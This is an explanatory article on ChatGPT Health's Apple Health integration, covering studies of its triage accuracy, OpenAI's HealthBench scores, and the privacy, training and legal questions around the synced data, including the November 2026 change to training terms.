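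Many of the free-text answers gave conditional advice. For the diabetes case without lab results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, see someone the same day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not check them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the six models tested, then had to assign each answer a single letter, and they often chose the one for "within 24–48 hours". In a real conversation, the patient could report the results and get a more definite answer.

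This is strong evidence that the 51.6 percent figure depends partly on the test format, but it does not show that the asthma advice was safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues question whether the asthma patient needed emergency care, partly based on one physician's opinion. In the original study, three physicians classified each case independently before agreeing on an answer, and they cited asthma guidelines.

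The way people phrase fitness questions can affect the answers they get. If someone asks "Should I run today, yes or no?", ChatGPT can't easily make its answer depend on how their knee feels. Without the yes-or-no restriction, it can ask about the knee first. In the models' free-form answers, 37 percent included at least one direct question to the patient.

### OpenAI's own tests and the models behind them

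ChatGPT Health runs on more than one model. According to OpenAI's July announcement, people on the Free plan had GPT-5.5 Instant and paid users had access to GPT-5.6 Sol. On launch day, the quality of answers about the same Apple Health data could therefore differ between free and paid users.

OpenAI's main published measure of answer quality is HealthBench Professional, which grades answers to difficult health tasks against criteria that physicians helped write. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a test for clinicians' uses of AI, so it is only indirect evidence about fitness advice.

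Longer answers can meet more criteria without being more useful, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. An answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 3,228 characters and scored 64.1 before the adjustment. The penalty was 1,228 ÷ 500 × 1.47, or about 3.6 points, which left 60.5. This score measures how well the answers met the criteria, not the percentage of answers that were correct.

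On August 6, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) introduced new versions of two ChatGPT models, Luna and Sol. The table shows the adjusted scores and a score for physician-written answers, which comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

| Model or author | Who had it in ChatGPT | HealthBench Professional |
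|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Free users at the July launch | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July version | Paid users at the July launch | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | Free and Go users from August 6 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | Plus and Pro users from August 6 | 54.0 |
| Physicians, with web access and unlimited time | — | 43.7 |

The models for free and paid users scored about 22 points apart at launch and about 10 points apart by August. The August version of Sol scored lower than the July version. OpenAI may have tested them with different amounts of reasoning, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that answers got worse for paying users.

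The score for GPT-5.5 Instant is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier claim about it. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) described the model's performance on the most difficult health tests as comparable to that of the company's best reasoning models. But in the July system card, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4 on HealthBench Professional, 13 points below the 51.8 for the reasoning model GPT-5.5. The June claim was based on several tests combined, and OpenAI may have used other settings, so the two results may not be directly comparable.

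The June article also compared models with physicians. OpenAI had physicians write answers to typical health conversations, with web access and no time limit but without AI. A separate panel reviewed 3,500 answers from physicians and models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians' on accuracy, communication and other qualities, and found that they less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for needed context. These results are more relevant to ordinary users than a test of clinicians' tasks, but OpenAI ran the comparison itself and did not describe using any wearable data.

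OpenAI also found that the share of health answers flagged for a possible factual error had fallen by 71 percent in two months. It did not give the original share. The share could have fallen from 10 percent to 2.9 percent or from 1 percent to 0.29 percent, and the risks to users would be very different.

Progress looks slower on the original HealthBench, which covers health questions more broadly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0 in July, slightly below the 57.7 that OpenAI lists for the much older GPT-5. OpenAI believes its best models are approaching the highest score the test can reliably measure. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar found that few of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations involved self-tracked data, so even a large improvement would be weak evidence that ChatGPT had become better at using Apple Health data.

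The models have changed again since August. In September, OpenAI announced a new model for Plus and Pro users, among others, in *GPT-6 Astra*. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) revised Astra's HealthBench scores in the system card because it had run the tests with a wrong setting. Anyone comparing Astra with an earlier model should use the corrected scores.

### Whether connecting the data improves the answers

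None of these scores measures how much Apple Health data adds to an answer. Researchers could test this by asking ChatGPT the same fitness questions with the data connected and disconnected, then having doctors or trainers compare the answers without knowing which was which. OpenAI says physicians tested ChatGPT Health extensively with connected health data before the July release, but the announcement includes no figures from that testing.

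In *WearableQA*, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 60.2 percent to 17.3 percent when Lee and colleagues withheld all the wearable data, even though the model still had each person's blood tests and personal details. This confirms that a model needs wearable data to answer questions about it, but some advice may not require it. For example, a beginner who wants a plan for a first 5-kilometer run might get an equally good one by describing their current routine in two sentences.

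When the researchers removed only the older data, accuracy fell from 75.9 percent to 39.8 percent on questions that depend on a person's usual level, but barely changed on questions about a recent period. An iPhone user who shares only the past 30 days can therefore expect ChatGPT to have more trouble recognizing what is unusual for them, at least until newer readings build up.

The triage study also tested ChatGPT with and without typed clinical data. In cases with one correct answer, ChatGPT was right 78 percent of the time with the data and 55 percent without it, which works out to 187 and 131 of 240 responses. Most of the improvement came from cases where the patient could safely stay at home. Without test results or vital signs, ChatGPT recommended a doctor for nearly all of these patients. Apple Health data would probably help less with such decisions, because step counts are less informative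 about illness than lab results.

Fowler's grade rose from F to D after he connected his medical records. The rise may have been chance rather than an effect of the extra data, because the grade later varied from F to B with the same sources connected.

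## Privacy, model training and the law

Since November 19, 2026, OpenAI's terms have allowed it to improve its models with conversations that refer to a person's Apple Health data, unless that person has turned off model improvement. OpenAI still promises not to train on the synced data. HIPAA, the US law on health data held by providers and insurers, doesn't cover ChatGPT Health, so users have to rely on OpenAI's promises, Apple's rules for apps, a few state laws and the Federal Trade Commission.

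### Who can read the synced data

OpenAI encrypts all ChatGPT conversations in storage and in transit. Connected health data get "additional encryption protections", which OpenAI does not describe. In January, OpenAI promoted "purpose-built encryption and isolation", but the July redesign removed much of that isolation by letting ChatGPT use the data in any chat.

This encryption protects the data from someone who steals a disk or intercepts a connection, but not from OpenAI, whose systems have to decrypt a heart rate before ChatGPT can discuss it. Apple's end-to-end encryption of health data in iCloud protects the data even from Apple, which has no key. Connecting Apple Health therefore creates a copy that OpenAI can read, even if no company could read the user's data before.

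OpenAI's contractors may also handle the data. Its Health Privacy Notice lists providers of hosting, cloud computing, customer service and safety monitoring, without naming them, and says they may act only on OpenAI's instructions. In January, OpenAI was working with b.well, which Smithsonian Magazine's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Health Can Understand Users' Medical Data* describes as a network that stores health data for hospitals and insurers. The ChatGPT app reads Apple Health directly on the phone, so b.well's role probably concerns medical records.

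OpenAI can also disclose personal data to outsiders when the law requires it, or when it believes in good faith that the law does. Other grounds include preventing fraud, protecting people's safety and completing a business transaction. The broadest ground is a violation of its terms or the law, which OpenAI determines "in our sole discretion". OpenAI says it does not sell users' personal data, including health data.

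### What deletion removes

To disconnect Apple Health, the user opens Health > Accounts, selects the three-dot menu beside Apple Health, and chooses Manage and Disconnect. OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but any data ChatGPT has already quoted in a conversation stays there until the user deletes that conversation.

| Action | What OpenAI deletes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect Apple Health | Synced Apple Health data, within 30 days | Conversations and memories |
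| Delete a conversation | That conversation, normally within 30 days | Synced data and any separately saved memories |
| Lock a conversation | Nothing | Everything, hidden from the ordinary chat history |
| Turn off model improvement | Nothing | Everything |

According to *Is ChatGPT Safe?* (Carter, 2026), OpenAI can keep deleted chats beyond the usual 30 days for legal or safety reasons. In 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, which affected many users for several months. The order came before ChatGPT Health existed, but a similar one could delay the deletion of health conversations.

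Users can also ask OpenAI to export or delete their personal data through its Privacy Portal, and the request includes data from ChatGPT Health.

### What changed on training

In July, OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models, the large general models behind ChatGPT, on synced data. It made the same promise for conversations that used these data, "regardless of the model-training setting you choose for ChatGPT". A user could allow training on their other chats, and OpenAI would still not train these models on a chat that used their synced sleep data.

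The help page that OpenAI was publishing on November 3 still had both promises. In the notice dated November 19, OpenAI kept the one about synced data and dropped the one about conversations:

| Material | July promise | Terms since November 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Synced data, such as stored heart rate readings | No training | No training |
| Conversations that refer to synced data | No training, whatever the setting | Depends on the setting |
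| Content derived from synced data | Not mentioned separately | Depends on the setting |
| Other conversations | Depends on the setting | Depends on the setting |

OpenAI's only stated reason for using the conversations is to "help make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant". This is plausible, because real conversations contain follow-up questions and corrections, and the published tests of health answers include little wearable data. But it does not explain why OpenAI put the conversations under a setting that is on by default instead of asking people to opt in.

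The change appears to have drawn no press coverage or published criticism by early December. News articles from the launch, such as *OpenAI once again makes the case for giving ChatGPT your health records* (Campbell, 2026), report the July promise and could mislead people who read them now.

OpenAI does not define "content derived from" the data, though a summary or a workout plan would seem to qualify. It also does not say whether the new wording covers conversations from before November 19, when the old promise applied. Early testers' old chats stay under the January version's separate controls, but it is unclear whether they remain off limits for training.

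### How a heart rate figure enters a conversation

Suppose a user's resting heart rate averaged 58 beats per minute in October and 64 in November.

1. The iPhone app copies the readings to OpenAI. They are synced data, which OpenAI promises not to use for training.
2. The user asks whether their resting heart rate has changed. ChatGPT retrieves the readings and replies that the average rose from 58 to 64.
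3. The two averages are now part of the conversation. OpenAI includes both the user's prompts and the model's responses in the material it may use to improve its models, so the setting determines whether it can use this reply.

Two averages reveal much less than two months of readings. But if the user asks for a table of daily resting heart rates, the reply will contain 61 figures, and the same rule applies to all of them. The amount of health data available for training therefore depends on how much of it ChatGPT quotes.

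### Turning model improvement off

The setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for personal accounts. Users can turn it off under Settings > Data controls. Turning it off on one device turns it off for the whole account, according to OpenAI's *Does the "Improve the model for everyone" setting sync*.

Turning the setting off protects only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Someone who relied on the July promise and left it on may want to change it before asking ChatGPT more about their Apple Health data. The same page mentions a separate control for voice conversations.

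If a user rates a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may use the whole conversation for training even when the training setting is off, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. This exception is easy to trigger by accident. A person who gives a thumbs down because ChatGPT got their step count wrong could make the rest of the chat available for training too.

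Users can keep a conversation out of training without changing their account by using a temporary chat. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* confirms that OpenAI doesn't train on these chats, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If users want ChatGPT to read their health data in a temporary chat, they have to choose a personalized one.

Some users doubt that the setting stays off. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, describes a September discussion on the forum Hacker News where people reported that the setting was on again after an app update or a change of plan. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. The reports are anecdotal, and some users may have misremembered their choice, but checking the setting takes a few seconds. The blog also mentions a "Do not train on my content" request in the Privacy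 Portal, which OpenAI says is enough on its own.

AARP, the US organization for older people, warns that none of these steps stops OpenAI from storing conversations or using them for other purposes. For example, OpenAI can still use health information for customer support and to investigate misuse.

### Advertising

OpenAI shows ads to some adults on the Free and Go plans, both of which include ChatGPT Health. It promises not to target ads using synced data. In July the promise also covered conversations that used the data, but the November notice and the current help page mention only the synced data.

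This does not show that OpenAI now targets ads using health conversations. OpenAI said the change was about model improvement, and when it announced its ad tests in January 2026, it said ads would not appear near sensitive topics such as health. But the documents that cover ChatGPT Health no longer contain an explicit promise about these conversations, so a Free plan user who tells ChatGPT that their watch shows poor sleep has less assurance than they had in October.

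OpenAI's general privacy policy has also changed as its advertising business has grown. Paubox's *OpenAI ad policy update puts healthcare AI governance back in focus* quotes an April 30 revision under which OpenAI may receive information from advertisers, including about purchases, to measure how well ads work. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' policies, reported that the revised policy also allows OpenAI to share personal data with marketing partners. The health notice doesn't list marketing partners among the recipients. But the notice supplements the general policy, and OpenAI doesn't say which takes priority if they conflict.

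### Sharing through other plugins

ChatGPT can act through other connected services, so it could disclose health data without anyone breaking into OpenAI's systems. Additional safeguards check that a disclosure matches the user's request. If the user asks ChatGPT to email a training plan to a running partner, for example, including the week's planned distances would match the request, but adding the user's resting heart rate or a prescription probably would not.

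For some sensitive actions, ChatGPT may also ask the user to confirm. This confirmation is separate from the permission to read the data, which by default no longer involves a prompt. OpenAI tests the safeguards with red-team exercises, in which testers try to make the system leak health information. It has not published the results, so outsiders cannot tell how often the safeguards fail.

A confirmation helps only if the user reads what ChatGPT is about to send. Disconnecting Apple Health does not retrieve an email ChatGPT has already sent, and the recipient's email provider stores that email under its own rules.

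### Why HIPAA does not apply

HIPAA covers healthcare providers, insurers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and the contractors ("business associates") that handle patient data for them. Perrone (2026) explains in *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot* that violations can lead to fines and even prison, but that the law doesn't apply to companies that design chatbots.

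HIPAA can apply to a technology company that works for a hospital and signs a business associate agreement. OpenAI does not offer this agreement for ChatGPT Health, which it does not intend for clinical use. OpenAI's separate products for hospitals and doctors support HIPAA compliance. HIPAA can therefore protect a blood pressure reading in a hospital's system but not the same reading in the patient's ChatGPT account.

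In The Record's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*, Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said that sharing medical records with the January version would remove their HIPAA protection, "which is dangerous". HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy but not the one OpenAI receives, and this has not changed since January. OpenAI points to its own safeguards, such as encryption, user controls and limits on training. These may work well, but they do not replace a law that a patient or regulator can invoke.

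The objection is weaker for Apple Health data than for medical records. HIPAA usually does not cover step and heart rate data on a person's own iPhone, so sharing it with ChatGPT removes no HIPAA protection. The user does give up Apple's technical barrier against any company reading the data.

### Washington's and Nevada's laws

OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that some of the information may be "Consumer Health Data" under laws in Washington and Nevada. Both states passed these laws in 2023 to cover health data outside HIPAA, and the laws took effect for most companies in March 2024.

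Washington's My Health My Data Act covers information that can be linked to a person and identifies their physical or mental health, including vital signs and bodily measurements. A company has to publish a privacy policy for this data. It needs consent to collect or share more than necessary for the service the person requested, and a signed authorization to sell any of it. People can find out which third parties received their data, withdraw consent and have the data deleted. The company must pass deletion requests on to its contractors and anyone else who received the data.

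Nevada's law has similar rules on consent, sale and deletion. The main difference is that people in Washington can sue a company themselves under the state's consumer protection law, while in Nevada only the state can enforce the act.

Washington's consent rules could affect the November change. A company that wants to use health data for a purpose its earlier policy didn't list must first disclose the purpose and get the person's consent, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. A setting that is on by default may not meet these requirements for conversations people had under the July promise. But OpenAI may have asked some users for consent separately, or may not be using the older conversations. No court or regulator appears to have considered the question.

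### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule applies to companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records. The FTC defines these as electronic records that can draw health information from multiple sources and that the company manages mainly for the individual. ChatGPT Health seems to fit this definition because it combines Apple Health data with hospital records and lab results, but the FTC has not publicly classified it.

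After a breach, a company must notify the people affected without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the company must notify the FTC at the same time. It must also notify the news media in any state where at least 500 residents are affected. The rule covers only unsecured data, so the theft of properly encrypted files without the key would not trigger it.

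Under the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, breaches include hacks and disclosures that the user did not authorize, even deliberate ones by the company. In 2023 the FTC used the rule against GoodRx, a prescription-discount company that the agency accused of sharing users' health information with Facebook and Google for advertising. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million.

That case weakens a claim in EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), a repost of a July article from Startup Fortune. According to the article, a hospital cannot sell a diagnosis to an advertiser, but OpenAI "faces no such federal constraint today". HIPAA's restriction does not apply to OpenAI, but selling a user's diagnosis without permission could violate the breach rule. It would also contradict OpenAI's promise not to sell personal data, and the FTC can act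 against a company that deceives consumers about its practices.

In February 2024, under its previous leadership, the FTC also warned that a company could be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly rewrote its privacy policy so that it could train AI on data it already held. OpenAI did publish a dated notice, and its help page describes the new rule plainly. The warning's relevance depends on facts OpenAI hasn't disclosed, mainly whether it told existing users directly and whether it trains on their earlier conversations.

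### How the FDA treats wellness software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A 2016 law excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. Under its general wellness policy, which it revised in January 2026, the FDA also does not enforce its device requirements for low-risk products that make only wellness claims.

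Advice to take a brisk walk after dinner is clearly wellness advice. A statement that someone's heart readings suggest a particular disease is much closer to diagnosis, and explaining an abnormal lab result falls between the two. Congress also excluded some software that supports medical decisions, but only if it is for health professionals, so a consumer product cannot rely on that exclusion.

OpenAI's disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment supports treating ChatGPT Health as a wellness product, but the FDA can also consider how a company promotes a product and what the product does. OpenAI mentions no FDA authorization in its announcement or help page. If the feature counts as wellness software, the FDA has not checked the accuracy of its answers, and the absence of regulation does not mean the agency considers the feature reliable.

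### Apple's rules for apps that use HealthKit

Apple can remove an app from its App Store for misusing health data, which gives it some power over OpenAI independent of any health privacy law. Its App Review Guidelines, as worded in 2025, prohibit apps from using HealthKit data for "advertising, marketing, or other use-based data mining purposes other than improving health management". Apps may use the data to improve health management or for health research, but only with the user's permission.

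Apple's developer guide adds that an app may display ads but may not use HealthKit data to serve them. Developers may not sell the data to advertising platforms or data brokers. They may share the data with another company only with the user's express permission, and generally only if that company also provides health or fitness services to the user.

OpenAI's promise not to use synced data to target ads is therefore also a condition of offering ChatGPT on the iPhone. Apple's rules are less clear about training. OpenAI could argue that a "more capable health assistant" improves health management, and that users give permission through the model improvement setting. A critic could reply that a general-purpose model has many other uses, and that a default setting is weak evidence of permission. It is also unclear from Apple's wording whether a heart rate still counts as HealthKit data once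 ChatGPT has quoted it in a reply.

No published source appears to apply these rules to the November change, and Apple has not publicly commented on it. The ChatGPT app remains available, but that does not mean Apple has reviewed and approved the new terms.

### Other objections from privacy advocates

Most of the detailed criticism dates from January, when OpenAI still kept health chats in a separate space. Geoghegan told The Record that OpenAI was bound only by its own promises and could change its terms at any time. She overlooked the FTC and state laws, but she was right about the terms. OpenAI excluded health conversations from training in January and withdrew that protection about ten months later. In the current notice, OpenAI says it will publish updates with their effective date and "may" email users about material changes.

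Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued that the separation between health data and memories from other chats had to be "airtight" as OpenAI explored advertising. OpenAI addressed this at the time with the separate space, which it ended in July. It now relies on the promise about synced data, the user's permission setting and the option of a project with its own memory.

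In a statement published in Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* (2026), Crawford argued more broadly that companies outside HIPAA set their own rules, so inadequate policies could put sensitive information "in real danger". *The health AI agent rush*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that five large technology companies launched health AI products between January and March 2026. It adds that people ask chatbots about their symptoms under the same default privacy settings as when they ask for a birthday card. The same default for model training now also applies to conversations that use Apple Health data.

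He also asked how OpenAI would handle law enforcement requests and whether it would inform the user. This matters especially for reproductive health, because some US states prosecute people over abortions. In its current notice, OpenAI says it may disclose data to meet a legal obligation, but does not say whether it tells the user or when it would contest a demand. Apple Health can store menstrual cycle data, and OpenAI has not said whether ChatGPT requests it. If the category appears on the permission screen, the user can leave it off.

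The Record also pointed to the bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe, whose customers learned in 2025 that their data were part of the sale. OpenAI promises not to sell personal data, but it reserves the right to disclose data "in connection with a business transaction". It does not explain in the notice whether a buyer would have to keep its promises on training and advertising. Users could delete their data before a sale, as many 23andMe customers tried to do, but they would need to disconnect Apple Health and delete their health conversations separately.
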